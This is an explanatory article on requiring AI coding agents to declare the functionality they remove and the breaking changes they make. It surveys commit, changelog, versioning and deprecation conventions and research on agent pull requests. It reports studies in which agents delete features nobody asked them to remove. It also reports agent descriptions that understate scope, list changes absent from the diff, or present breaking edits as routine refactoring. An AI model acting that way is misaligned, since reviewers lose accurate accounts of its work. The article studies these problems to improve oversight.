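# Requiring AI coding agents to declare removals and breaking changes

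## What does it mean for a coding agent to declare a removal?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop, with little supervision, until it finishes a task. At each turn the model proposes a step, such as opening a file or running the tests, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of such agents in 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted one by February 2026.

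When a coding agent edits software, it may delete parts that people rely on. A declaration rule requires the agent to tell them what functionality its change drops and what existing uses it breaks. A project can put the rule in a rules file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before it starts work. Applying the rule requires some care in deciding what counts as a removal and what counts as telling someone.

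### How an agent's work reaches a person

The most complete record of an edit is the diff, the line-by-line list of what a change adds to the code and deletes from it. Version control software computes the diff from the files, so the agent has no control over its wording. The agent writes the other records itself, in prose. A commit message is a short note stored with each saved step in the project's history. A pull request description accompanies a proposed set of changes, often several commits, that other people can review before anyone merges it into the main code. The final report is the message the agent writes when it stops, telling its user what it did.

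Not every task produces all of these. Some agents stop at the final report, while others commit their work or open a pull request. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, that agent works on a separate branch, writes its own commit messages, and opens a pull request only if the user wants one. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that agents may also revise a pull request after a reviewer comments on it. The diff can then change while the description stays the same.

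Reviewers rely on pull request descriptions partly because they are short of time. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a theory of code review from blog posts and Reddit threads, where practitioners repeatedly complained that agents produce code faster than people can read it. One wrote that engineers with hundreds of AI-generated pull requests to review are "skimming, not reading". These opinions don't measure how carefully people read, but they fit the results of a small survey (57 valid responses) by Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*. In that survey, 60% of respondents rated descriptions as very or extremely important for review, partly because descriptions help them find the relevant parts of a complex change and serve as documentation later.

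Reviewers also have little besides the description to rely on. A reviewer puzzled by a colleague's change can ask the colleague. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional review of an agent's change offers only the diff and the agent's own description, and leaves out the trajectory, the log of what the agent read, tried, ran and abandoned. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) calls descriptions the primary channel between agents and human reviewers for much the same reason.

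Sometimes no one reviews a change, and the agent's prose may then be the only account of it that anyone reads. It is hard to say how often this happens. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests. But among projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, the share was 29% for agents and 35% for humans. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to around the human rate of 14% by early 2026.

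### Removals and breaking changes

A removal is an edit that takes away something the software could do or check. Moving or renaming code is not a removal, since the software can still do what that code did. A breaking change is an edit that makes existing correct use of the software's public interface fail or behave differently. The public interface consists of the functions, parameters, commands, settings and formats that users or other programs rely on.

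Maintainers partly decide where a project's public interface ends. Griffe's *Checking APIs*, a documentation page for a tool that compares two versions of a Python package and lists what broke, states that "your public API is what you say it is". In *PEP 387*, the compatibility policy of the Python language, Peterson (2009) defines a backward-incompatible change as one after which "preexisting code ceases to comparatively function", and concedes that the definition is not concrete. The policy's list of what it protects includes a function's name, the order of its arguments and the value it returns for given arguments, although reasonable bug fixes may alter that value. Names that begin with an underscore are private by convention, and test suites are also outside the interface.

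Removals and breaking changes often overlap. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a literature review covering five ecosystems, found that removing an element of the public interface was consistently among the most common syntactic breaks, meaning breaks that alter the form of the interface. But many breaking changes remove nothing. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) gives an example from lodash, a JavaScript library. In version 3.10.1, a program could call `_.sample()` to get three random elements. In version 4.17.21, the same call returns one element, and a new function, `_.sampleSize()`, returns the three. This is not a removal, because the capability survived under another name, but programs that made the old call broke. It is a behavioural break, in which the old call is still valid and compilers report no error.

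Conversely, an agent can remove something without breaking any existing program. If it deletes a test, or an internal check that rejects malformed input, correct uses of the code still work. But the project loses a safeguard, and its maintainers may not notice until something goes wrong.

An example will make the distinctions easier to apply. Suppose a user asks an agent to "simplify the export module" of a small Python library, currently at version 2.3.0. The agent opens a pull request whose diff contains five edits:

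| Edit | Removal? | Breaking change? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) deletes the public function `export_xml` | yes | yes |
| (b) makes the `encoding` parameter of `export_csv` required | no | yes |
| (c) changes the default date format | no | yes |
| (d) deletes the test for `export_xml` | yes | no |
| (e) moves a private helper function to another file | no | no |

The description reads, in full, "Refactor export module, clean up".

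Edit (a) is the clear case because the library can no longer write XML, and any program that imports the function fails at once. After edit (b), the library can still write every CSV file it could before, but calls that left out the encoding now fail. Edit (c) is worse because programs that relied on the default keep running but write their dates differently. Griffe's documentation warns that changed defaults of this kind break users' code silently. A maintainer might defend (c) as a bug fix if the old format contradicted the documentation, but nothing in the example suggests that it did. Edit (d) follows from (a), since a test for a missing function can only fail. It still deserves a mention because deleting the test also removes the failure that would have alerted someone to (a). Edit (e) changes nothing that a user or a tester could observe.

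The description "Refactor export module" is worse than saying nothing, because refactoring means restructuring code while preserving its behaviour, which gives a reader some reason to expect that no user will notice. People also misuse the word. *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) notes that developers often mix refactoring with edits that change behaviour. They can also change behaviour by accident. In one case from *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025), the maintainer of a Java library simplified some code by using a built-in conversion from arrays to lists. The lists the library returned could no longer grow or shrink, and altering one now altered the original array too.

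### Requested and declared are different questions

When people complain that an agent deleted something, they may mean that nobody asked for the deletion or that nobody heard about it. These are separate complaints, and all four combinations can occur. Here they are for `export_xml`:

| | Declared | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The user asks the agent to drop XML export. The description reads "Remove `export_xml` and its test". | The user asks the agent to drop XML export. The description reads "Clean up export module". |
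| Unrequested | The user asks for a simpler module. The description reads "Remove `export_xml`, which nothing in the project calls". | The user asks for a simpler module. The description reads "Refactor export module, clean up". |

Researchers have studied both requested and unrequested deletions by coding agents. In *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to remove statements that record what a program does as it runs. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to repair code that violated a project's rules, and they sometimes got rid of the violation by deleting the feature that contained it, which nobody had asked them to do.

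A requested removal still needs a declaration, because the person who reads the change is often not the person who asked for it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that, where a project requires approvals, a user's own approval of a pull request they had Copilot write does not count towards the required number. Someone else has to approve it, and that person may never have seen the request. Whoever compiles the release notes six months later may not have seen it either.

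Requests are also vague. One user who asks an agent to "simplify the export module" may want fewer formats, while another wants the same formats from less code, so it can be unclear whether the request covers deleting `export_xml`. The agent must declare the deletion either way. This seems useful in practice, because a reviewer can check whether a description names a removal by comparing it with the code change, whereas checking whether the user wanted the removal means interpreting the request. Declaring an unrequested removal doesn't excuse it. A maintainer who reads "Remove `export_xml`" can still refuse the change, and the declaration is meant to make that possible.

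A statement counts as a declaration only if it names the thing removed or broken. "Clean up" suggests deletion but doesn't name what was deleted, so in the example (a) and (d) are undeclared removals. The two other breaking changes are also undeclared. Declarations can be measured by completeness, the share of actual removals and breaking changes that the agent declared, and accuracy, the share of declared ones that actually occurred. Suppose the description had read "Remove `export_xml` and `export_json`", but the diff didn't remove `export_json`. The agent would have declared one of the four reportable edits, for 25% completeness, and one of its two claims would be true, for 50% accuracy. Gong and colleagues call the false claim a phantom change, meaning a change listed in the description but absent from the diff. Their separate category for descriptions that omit significant changes, "scope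 understated", would cover significant undeclared removals.

A complete declaration for the example takes three sentences: "Removes `export_xml` and its test. `export_csv` now requires `encoding`. The default date format has changed." Edit (e) needs no mention. The content matters more here than the format, though many projects already have fixed formats for such statements in commit messages and changelogs.

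### Why not just read the diff?

The first reason for the rule is that reviewers can easily overlook a deletion. They pay less attention to files further down a list. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 developers, who were 64% less likely to find a defect in the last file than in the first. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so in a Python project that keeps its code under `src` and its tests under `tests`, the deleted test from edit (d) would tend to appear near the end. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) also warns that unrelated work in the same pull request can hide critical changes. A project can't count on authors to mention deletions either. In the 80,000 pull requests that Pirouzkhah and colleagues analysed, those that deleted more files were slightly less likely to have a description.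 That data dates from 2019 or earlier, so it reflects the habits of people, not agents.

The other argument is that only the author knows the intent. A reviewer can see in the diff that `export_xml` was deleted but not why, and would treat a deliberate cut differently from a mistake. This argument is somewhat weaker for agents than for people. Practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues complain that no human ever formed an intent behind agent-written code, and an agent's stated reason may not be what produced the edit. Estes and colleagues therefore want an agent's reasoning labelled for reviewers as its explanation rather than as observed fact. What a declaration says was removed is more reliable than the reason it gives, because anyone can check the diff to see whether `export_xml` is gone.

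But one could object that a declaration is redundant because the diff already shows what was removed. A program generates the diff, which is complete and cannot include changes that were never made. GitHub tells users to check Copilot's pull requests thoroughly before merging them. A reviewer who follows that advice will see every deleted line, and a summary by the agent would only repeat that information less reliably.

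The diff does show every deleted line, as the objection says, but it doesn't mark which deletions matter. *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021) explains that a diff represents a moved function as deleted lines in one place and added lines in another, possibly in a distant file. Where the lines are deleted, edit (e) therefore looks just like edit (a), and the reviewer has to search the rest of the diff to tell them apart. *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (2024) shows that ordinary diff tools can make even a plain deletion confusing, using the example of a change that removes two methods and adds comments to the others. Edit (c) may be a single altered line that is easy to see, but its consequences are in other people's programs, which the diff doesn't include.

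A declaration turns this open-ended search into a specific question that the reviewer can answer in seconds. It also helps people who will never open the diff, such as a user deciding whether to upgrade. The objection still holds for omissions. A description that names two removals is no evidence that there isn't a third, so a reviewer who wants to be sure still has to read the diff or run a tool that does.

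## Which existing conventions announce dropped functionality?

A declaration rule can borrow the conventions programmers already use to announce removals. An author can mark a removal in the commit message, list it in a changelog, signal it through the version number, or give advance notice under a deprecation policy. Each reaches different people, so deleting a widely used function may call for all of them.

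### Marking the commit

Conventional Commits, now at version 1.0.0, specifies a format for commit messages that both people and programs can read. A message opens with a type, such as `feat` for a new feature or `fix` for a bug fix. An optional scope in brackets names the part of the code, followed by a colon and a short description. The author may add a longer body below that, and then footers, which are labelled lines such as `Refs: #123`.

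Version 1.0.0 requires authors to mark every breaking change, either in the prefix (the type and optional scope) or in a footer. In the prefix, the author puts an exclamation mark directly before the colon, as in `feat(api)!:`. A footer entry begins with `BREAKING CHANGE:`, in capitals, and describes the break. An author who uses the exclamation mark may leave out the footer, but then the short description must describe the break. A message such as `refactor(export)!: clean up`, with no footer, therefore doesn't comply.

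Copies of the specification differ on how to mark a breaking change. Kapeli's *Conventional Commits* requires both the footer and the exclamation mark. An early beta of Conventional Commits recognised only `BREAKING CHANGE:` at the start of the body or footer, and only in `feat` and `fix` commits. Some projects tighten the rule on purpose. *Commit message guidelines*, one project's variant, always requires the exclamation mark so that breaking changes stand out in the commit log. A language model's training data probably included several of these versions, so a rules file should state which one to follow. Requiring both the footer and the exclamation mark is safest because it satisfies version 1.0.0 and the two stricter variants.

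Release tools use the marker to set version numbers and generate changelogs. A tool can work out the next version number from the commits since the last release. A `fix` raises the last part, a `feat` raises the middle part, and a marked breaking change of any type raises the first part. Types such as `refactor` and `chore` don't affect the number unless they carry a marker. The documentation for conventional-changelog, a changelog generator, gives the example of a `perf` commit that removes the `graphiteWidth` option. The generator lists the commit under performance improvements and, because of its breaking-change footer, also under breaking changes.

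### Listing it in the changelog

A changelog lists the notable changes in each version for people who use the code, while commit messages are mainly for people who work on it. Keep a Changelog, a widely imitated format, sorts entries into six categories: Added, Changed, Deprecated, Removed, Fixed and Security.

The Deprecated section lists features that still work but will soon be removed, and the Removed section lists features that are already gone. The format is meant to let users upgrade to a version that lists the deprecations, stop using those features, and then upgrade safely to the version that removes them.

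There is no category for breaking changes. If a function gains a required parameter, the entry belongs under Changed, where it may be listed among edits that break nothing. Maintainers can label the breaking entries to distinguish them. The changelog for version 8.0.0 of commander.js, a JavaScript library, puts "Breaking:" before the relevant items under Changed (reproduced in Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*).

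Keep a Changelog sets a minimum: "If you do nothing else, list deprecations, removals, and any breaking changes". It also warns that a changelog listing only some of the important changes can be as dangerous as having none, because users may assume it is complete. An agent's incomplete description of its changes poses the same risk.

The format also recommends an "Unreleased" section at the top of the file, which collects entries until the next release. An agent can record a removal there in the same pull request that deletes the function, so nobody has to work out months later what was removed.

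### Raising the version number

Semantic Versioning (semver) gives each part of a version number a meaning. In 2.3.0, the major version is 2, the minor version is 3 and the patch version is 0. A project that adopts semver must first declare its public interface. After that, any incompatible change to the interface raises the major version and resets the other two parts to zero. Compatible additions raise the minor version, and compatible bug fixes raise the patch version.

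Under Semantic Versioning, a project must raise its major version when it removes a public function, because the change is incompatible, and its minor version when it deprecates one. The specification's FAQ also advises maintainers to deprecate a function before removing it, with "at least one minor release that contains the deprecation". This advice is a "should", while the major version rule is a "MUST", so a project that deletes a function without warning still complies if it raises the major version.

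Users can tell from a new major version number that something may have broken, but not what. The number changes from 2.3.0 to 3.0.0 whether the maintainers removed one function or forty, so it isn't a declaration on its own. Its advantage is that package managers can act on it. If a program accepts any version of a library from 2.3.0 up to but not including 3.0.0, its package manager may install 2.4.0 automatically and will hold back 3.0.0. If the maintainers mistakenly release a removal as 2.4.0, it reaches users who never chose to accept it.

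Semantic Versioning also has a large exemption, because anything may change at any time while the major version is zero. Projects can stay at that stage for years. *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (Modrzejewski, Rokita and Neumann, 2026) found that 19 of 49 packages were still at version zero in their latest release. Conventional Commits is stricter and advises developers to mark breaking changes from the start, as though they had already released the product.

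### Giving notice in advance

A deprecation policy sets how long a feature must keep working after its maintainers announce that they will remove it. Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, has an unusually detailed one. *PEP 387*, Peterson's compatibility policy, contains the rules for Python.

| What the maintainers want to remove | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Kubernetes: stable version of an interface | No removal within the same major version |
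| Kubernetes: beta version of an interface | 9 months or 3 minor releases, whichever is longer |
| Kubernetes: alpha version of an interface | None |
| Kubernetes: stable command or option for users | 12 months or 2 releases, whichever is longer |
| Kubernetes: stable command or option for administrators | 6 months or 1 release, whichever is longer |
| Kubernetes: other significant behaviour | 1 year |
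| Python: any public interface | Normally warnings in 2 minor versions, about 2 years; 5 years preferred |

The Kubernetes and Python deprecation policies call for warnings when someone uses a deprecated feature, which can reach people who never read a changelog. A deprecated Kubernetes command must print a warning. In Python, a deprecated function normally raises a `DeprecationWarning`, which should name the release in which the change will happen and link to a page where users can comment.

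Python's procedure spreads a removal over several releases. The developers discuss it in public, add a warning, wait, read the feedback, perhaps reconsider, and then delete the code. An agent that deletes a function in a single pull request skips all the earlier stages.

Python's version numbers don't follow Semantic Versioning. A feature that starts to raise warnings in Python 3.10 can disappear in 3.12, with no change to the major version. Peterson also allows a "soft" deprecation, which advises against using a feature in new code but implies no plan to remove it and raises no warning. Because "deprecated" is ambiguous on its own, an agent that uses the word should say whether and when the feature will be removed.

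These policies govern releases, which limits their use in reviewing a single pull request. The Kubernetes interface rules apply between official releases, not between arbitrary commits, so an agent could delete part of an interface and a maintainer could restore it before the next release without violating the policy. Both policies allow exceptions. Python's steering council can shorten the notice period for dangerously insecure features, for instance, and the Kubernetes project promises to announce every exception in its release notes.

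### The export module, correctly declared

In the example pull request, suppose the default date format went from DD/MM/YYYY to YYYY-MM-DD. A correct commit message for the whole change would be:

```
chore(export)!: remove export_xml, require encoding, change dates

Delete the test for export_xml along with the function.

BREAKING CHANGE: export_xml is gone; the library cannot write XML.
BREAKING CHANGE: export_csv now requires the encoding parameter.
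BREAKING CHANGE: dates now default to YYYY-MM-DD, not DD/MM/YYYY.
```

Conventional Commits has no type for removals, so choosing one is awkward. `chore` follows the specification's example of dropping support for an old platform, but a project could also define a `remove` type. The specification recommends splitting work of different types into separate commits. That would be sensible here because a maintainer could then accept the new date format and reject the removal of XML.

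The changelog entry, without its heading marks, would read:

```
[3.0.0] - 2026-12-05

Changed
- Breaking: `export_csv` now requires the `encoding` parameter.
- Breaking: dates now default to YYYY-MM-DD instead of DD/MM/YYYY.

Removed
- `export_xml`. The library can no longer write XML.
```

The version goes from 2.3.0 to 3.0.0, which any one of the three breaks would have required. The deleted test appears in the commit message but not in the changelog, since users of the library never ran it. The moved helper function appears in neither.

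A more cautious agent would deprecate `export_xml` first. Its pull request leaves the function and its test in place, and adds a warning whenever a program calls the function:

```
feat(export): deprecate export_xml

export_xml still works but now raises a DeprecationWarning.
Version 3.0.0 will remove it.
```

The changelog entry goes under Deprecated, and the next release is 2.4.0. The commit type is `feat`, even though the change adds no feature, because Semantic Versioning requires a new minor version for a deprecation and `feat` is the only type that a release tool translates into a minor version. With `chore` or `refactor`, the tool could produce the wrong version number.

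The other two breaks can wait for 3.0.0 too. Until then, calls that omit `encoding` or rely on the old date format could raise their own warnings, which is how Peterson wants Python's developers to handle changes in behaviour. The commit message and changelog entry for 3.0.0 will look the same as before, but users will have had a release in which to adapt or object.

This route makes version 2.4.0 slightly longer than 2.3.0, even though the user asked for a simpler module. But a mistake is easy to undo, because if customers do depend on XML export, the maintainers only have to delete a warning.

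### What the conventions leave out

An author can follow all of these conventions and still remove something without announcing it, because the conventions mainly protect people who use the public interface.

| Edit | Conventional Commits | Keep a Changelog | Semantic Versioning | Python's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a public function | Marker | Removed | Major version | Warn first |
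| Changes a public default | Marker | Changed | Major version | Warn first |
| Deletes a test | No marker | Only if notable | No major version | Exempt |
| Deletes a private feature | No marker | Only if notable | No major version | Exempt |

Deleted tests are the clearest gap in these conventions. Python's policy exempts test suites, which makes sense for a policy about users' programs but doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent has weakened the project's safeguards.

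Similarly, only the changelog has an obvious place for removals of private features, and maintainers decide which changes are notable enough to list. Keep a Changelog's own changelog lists an unused stylesheet under Removed in version 1.1.1, although no reader of the site would have noticed its absence. Many projects would leave that out. The problem is greater for an application that no other program imports, such as a company's internal website. It may have no declared interface and no numbered releases, so the version number and the breaking-change marker may not apply when an agent deletes its "Export" button.

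Changed defaults are harder to classify. The conventions cover them, but Semantic Versioning doesn't list what counts as incompatible, so developers have to recognise the break themselves. They often do. Among 1,519 breaking commits that developers had marked or otherwise documented, Kong and colleagues counted 203 changes to what happens when the caller leaves a value out. But such changes also slip into minor releases. *I depended on you and you broke me* (Venturini, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) describes version 4.3.0 of terser, a tool that compresses JavaScript, which began to wrap certain functions in an extra pair of brackets by default. The output still worked, but it broke another package's tests, which expected the old text.

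#### Removals under "refactor" and "chore"

The commit's type can also hide a removal, because readers and tools may skip commits labelled `refactor` or `chore`. Yet breaking changes often come from this kind of work. Kong and colleagues found that developers make breaking changes mainly to reduce redundant code, improve names and improve interface design. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* likewise concluded that maintenance and design improvements account for more breaking changes than new features do.

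Commit authors can mark such breaks correctly. Kong and colleagues quote a `refactor` commit whose footer states that the option `compiler` is now `runtimeCompiler`. Without that footer, the commit would have looked like routine tidying, and a changelog generator that lists only features and fixes would have omitted it. The specification doesn't require a marker when a commit removes a private feature or a test, so the message `refactor: simplify validation` can be compliant even when the commit deletes a safety check.

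Existing conventions can also fail to flag removals made by reverts. Undoing a commit that added a feature removes the feature, but Conventional Commits deliberately leaves the treatment of reverts to tool developers. According to the conventional-changelog documentation, if a commit that added an option and the commit that reverted it fall in different releases, the revert appears under "Reverts". Users who look only under "Breaking Changes" could miss that an option they had started to use is gone.

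#### How squashing loses a marker

Many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, which means that they combine its commits into one. The combined commit needs a new message, and a marker can disappear when someone writes it. Suppose the agent's pull request contains three commits:

```
refactor(export): move private helper
chore(export)!: remove export_xml
test(export): delete XML test
```

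The second commit message properly declares the break with an exclamation mark. The maintainer then squashes the three commits into one and keeps the pull request's title as the new message, `refactor: simplify export module`, which has no exclamation mark. Even if the merge form copies the three old lines into the body of the new message, the mark is no longer in the commit's prefix, where the specification requires it. A release tool that follows the specification finds no breaking change and doesn't raise the major version. If the same release contains an unrelated bug fix, users may receive the removal in a patch release, 2.3.1.

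Conventional Commits presents squashing as a convenience because it lets a lead maintainer tidy the messages of contributors who don't know the format. The maintainer can also add a breaking-change marker that the agent forgot, but in a hurry might drop one that the agent wrote. An agent can reduce this risk by putting the exclamation mark in the pull request's title and the `BREAKING CHANGE:` lines in its description, where the person merging it is more likely to see and copy them.

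### How often people announce their breaking changes

Studies of human developers give a baseline for judging agents, but their results range from developers documenting 95% of their breaking changes to naming fewer than 10% of their removals. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted.

#### Version numbers

*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021), the largest of these studies, examined 119,879 upgrades of libraries on Maven Central, the main repository for Java packages, using a program that compares the compiled code of two versions. Of these upgrades, 83.4% complied with semantic versioning, but that figure includes major releases, which are allowed to contain breaking changes. Among minor and patch releases, which are supposed to remain compatible, 20.1% contained a breaking change. That share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

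These breaks affected only 7.9% of the 293,817 programs in the study that used the libraries, because usually none of the programs used the broken parts. But Ochoa and colleagues counted only breaks that stop already compiled programs from linking to the new version. They would have missed a changed date format, for example, so 20.1% probably understates how often minor and patch releases broke something.

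The rate looks much lower for Rust. Nowak and Gruevski, in *semver violations are common better tooling is the answer*, scanned 14,389 minor and patch releases of the 1,000 most downloaded packages. They found violations in 3.22% of releases, although 17.2% of packages had at least one. The violations included 267 missing functions, spread over 50 releases. They confirmed each violation by generating a small program that compiled with the old version and failed with the new one.

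Nowak and Gruevski discarded about 10,000 further reports as wrong or inconclusive, their tool could detect only some kinds of break, and the most popular packages tend to have experienced maintainers. The figures therefore don't show that Rust programmers are six times as careful as Java programmers. A later Rust project goal, *Continue resolving cargo-semver-checks blockers for merging into cargo*, accordingly treats 3% as a lower bound.

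#### Written announcements

Even a correct version number doesn't identify what broke, so studies of written notices are more relevant to a declaration rule. The most favourable result comes from npm, the JavaScript package system. Kong and colleagues sampled 16,371 commits from 381 projects and, for each commit, ran the project's old tests on the new code. The tests exposed 173 breaking commits, of which developers had documented 165 (95.4%).

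That rate is probably higher than it would be for developers in general. A commit that fails the project's own tests is hard to overlook, since the author has to change the tests before they pass again. The projects were also relatively disciplined, with 198 of the 381 following the Conventional Commits format in more than 80% of their commits. A break also counted as documented if it was mentioned anywhere in a commit message, changelog, issue or pull request.

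Venturini and colleagues studied npm from the users' side. For each past release of 384 packages, they reinstalled the dependency versions it had used and ran the tests. They traced the failures to 64 breaking changes, including 28 introduced in minor releases and 28 in patch releases. The study looked for breaks in minor and patch updates, so these counts are weak evidence of how breaks divide among all releases. They found some documentation for 78.1% of the 64 changes.

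But much of that documentation, such as issue reports about the failure and notes on the eventual repair, came too late to warn anyone. In the study's breakdown, only 23 changelog entries and 5 pull requests documented the breaks when they were introduced. At most 28 of the 64 breaks (44%) therefore came with a written notice, and fewer if any had both. Users who had to repair the damage themselves took a median of 134 days.

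Python packages also have a mixed record of announcing breaking changes. In the 2022 paper that introduced the detection tool AexPy, Du and Ma looked for breaking changes in 45 packages. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, 114 of the 405 changes they examined (28%) were missing from the changelogs.

In the study closest to the question of removals, Modrzejewski and colleagues compared consecutive releases of 49 Python audio packages. They listed every module (a file or folder of code that a program can import) that was present in one release and absent from the next. Counting a deleted folder as one removal, they found 1,211. They then searched the release notes for each module's name and found 8.9% of the names. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand, and only about half referred to the deleted module, which lowers the estimate to 4.3%. The search found 7.4%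 of deleted public functions, classes and other names. Only two of the 1,211 module removals had been announced as deprecated one release earlier.

These figures overstate how often removals go unannounced. A search for names misses notes such as "complete refactor of libroom into C++", which did announce that a module had gone. Language models that checked the notes for announcements in any wording found one for 30.1% of the removals, although nobody compared their judgements with those of human readers. Some removals were also moves, with 22.3% of the deleted files reappearing under the same name elsewhere in the package. A move can still break programs that import from the old location. Version 0.0.11 of Coqui TTS, a speech package, moved several modules without keeping the old paths, and none of the eight entries in its release notes mentioned the change.

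The remaining gap between the npm and Python results comes partly from what counts as public. Modrzejewski and colleagues treated every module as public unless its name marked it as private, so their count may include many modules that no outsider ever used. Release notes mentioned 24.5% of removals at the top level of a package, which users see first, but only 7.8% of those further down. Developers and tools can disagree widely about what is public. In *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs* (2018), researchers asked developers about 151 edits that a tool had flagged as possible breaks, and their answers confirmed only 59. Most of the others were in code the developers considered internal or experimental.

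#### Why people stay silent

Developers sometimes think an announcement is unnecessary. Of 18 Java developers who answered a question about documentation in *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs*, 14 intended to document their breaking changes and four did not. Two of those four thought the changes were trivial and self-explanatory. Some developers also leave breaking changes unannounced because they are reluctant to raise the major version. In *major version numbers are not sacred* (2022), Tom Preston-Werner, who created Semantic Versioning, complains that developers "concoct elaborate justifications" for putting a breaking change in a minor release.

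Most of the Rust violations seem to have happened because maintainers didn't notice them. When Nowak and Gruevski privately contacted several of the maintainers, all of them confirmed the findings, and in most cases they hadn't known about the break. Very few violations were deliberate. A declaration rule can counter reluctance to report breaks and lower the threshold for mentioning them, but it helps less with breaks the author never noticed, unless it also requires the author to look for them.

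## How often do coding agents remove or break things?

In one set of Python projects, about one in nine pull requests from coding agents contained a change that could break other people's code. Removed features are harder to count automatically, so the rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from refactorings, deleted tests and reverted commits.

### Potential breaks in Python projects

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,191 agent pull requests with 1,402 human ones. Both sets come from AIDev (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset built from the work of five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Ferdous and colleagues kept only features, bug fixes, performance improvements, refactorings and chores, which left 4,798 agent and 1,026 human pull requests. They split these into patches, each consisting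 of one commit's changes to one file, and discarded tests, examples and other files outside the core source code, which left 23,333 agent patches and 36,991 human ones.

Tools such as AexPy need two complete versions of a package, but AIDev supplies diffs, so Ferdous and colleagues wrote a tool that works from those. A diff groups changed lines into blocks called hunks. For each hunk, the tool reconstructs the code before and after the edit and parses both versions into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure, such as where a function begins and what parameters it takes. It then checks the differences between the trees against 17 patterns of breaking change from AexPy, which cover removals, modifications and additions. If an agent deletes `export_xml`, the function appears in the old tree but not in the new one, and the tool flags the patch.

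The tool flagged potential breaks in 805 of the agents' patches (3.45%) and 2,733 of the humans' (7.40%). It found at least one in 11.3% of agent pull requests and 21.18% of human ones. Among the agents, Claude Code had the highest rate per patch (5.10%) and Codex the lowest (2.62%).

These breaks are only "potential" because the tool examines the form of the code and has no data on who uses it. It counts a deleted function even if no other program called it. It can also count a function nested inside another as public, even though outside code can't reach it. In the export example, it might flag the harmless move of a private helper as a deletion. But it would miss a new date format set inside a function's body, because the interface stays the same.

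Two of the researchers checked 94 flagged patches and judged the flag correct for 90 and 88 of them, respectively, so few flags were plain errors. They didn't check a sample of unflagged patches, so the number of missed breaks is unknown. The paper doesn't report how many of the breaks were removals.

### Breaks in refactorings and chores

Agents had the lower rate overall, but not for every kind of work:

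| Type of pull request | Agent patches with a potential break | Human patches with a potential break |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chore | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people when they generate code and riskier when they maintain it. The performance figures don't fit this conclusion, because the paper counts performance work as generation and agents had the higher rate there too.

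The rates for refactorings and chores matter for declarations because the labels come from what authors wrote about their changes. According to *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), AIDev labels a pull request by the Conventional Commits prefix in its title, such as `refactor:`, if it has one. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, classifies the rest, using the title and description according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). The labels therefore show roughly what a reviewer would have expected before opening the diff. About one in 15 agent patches presented as refactoring contained a potential break, as did about one in 11 presented as chores. Some authors may have declared the break further down in the description, but the study didn't check for this.

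The reversal may rest on a small number of pull requests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counted 896 chores among 33,549 agent pull requests in all languages. If Python projects are typical, Ferdous and colleagues had about 190 agent chores. Refactorings make up 5.6% of AIDev's human pull requests, which suggests about 80 human refactorings in the Python data. With so few, a single pull request that reorganises thirty files could noticeably shift the rates, and Ferdous and colleagues report no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

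The labels also contain errors. Peng and colleagues compared AIDev's labels with a researcher's judgement for 28 pull requests and found that the labels identified only 52.9% of the performance-related ones. They didn't run the same check for refactorings or chores.

### Do agents really break less than people?

The overall comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. Before discarding any files, Ferdous and colleagues had about 91 patches per human pull request and 16 per agent pull request. Merge commits may explain part of this gap, because bringing a branch up to date with the main code can create a merge commit that contains many changes other people made. In an earlier study of performance pull requests, also based on AIDev, Peng and colleagues had to discard 10,166 of 15,284 records because they came from merge commits. Ferdous and colleagues describe no such step. If they kept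 merge commits, their share of human pull requests with a break is probably too high, because each pull request had more patches that could contain one. The rate per patch could be too high or too low.

The human figures also suggest that a few very large pull requests dominate. The five human rates in the table can average 7.40% only if at least 85% of the patches came from feature pull requests. Across all languages, features make up about 39% of AIDev's human pull requests of these five types.

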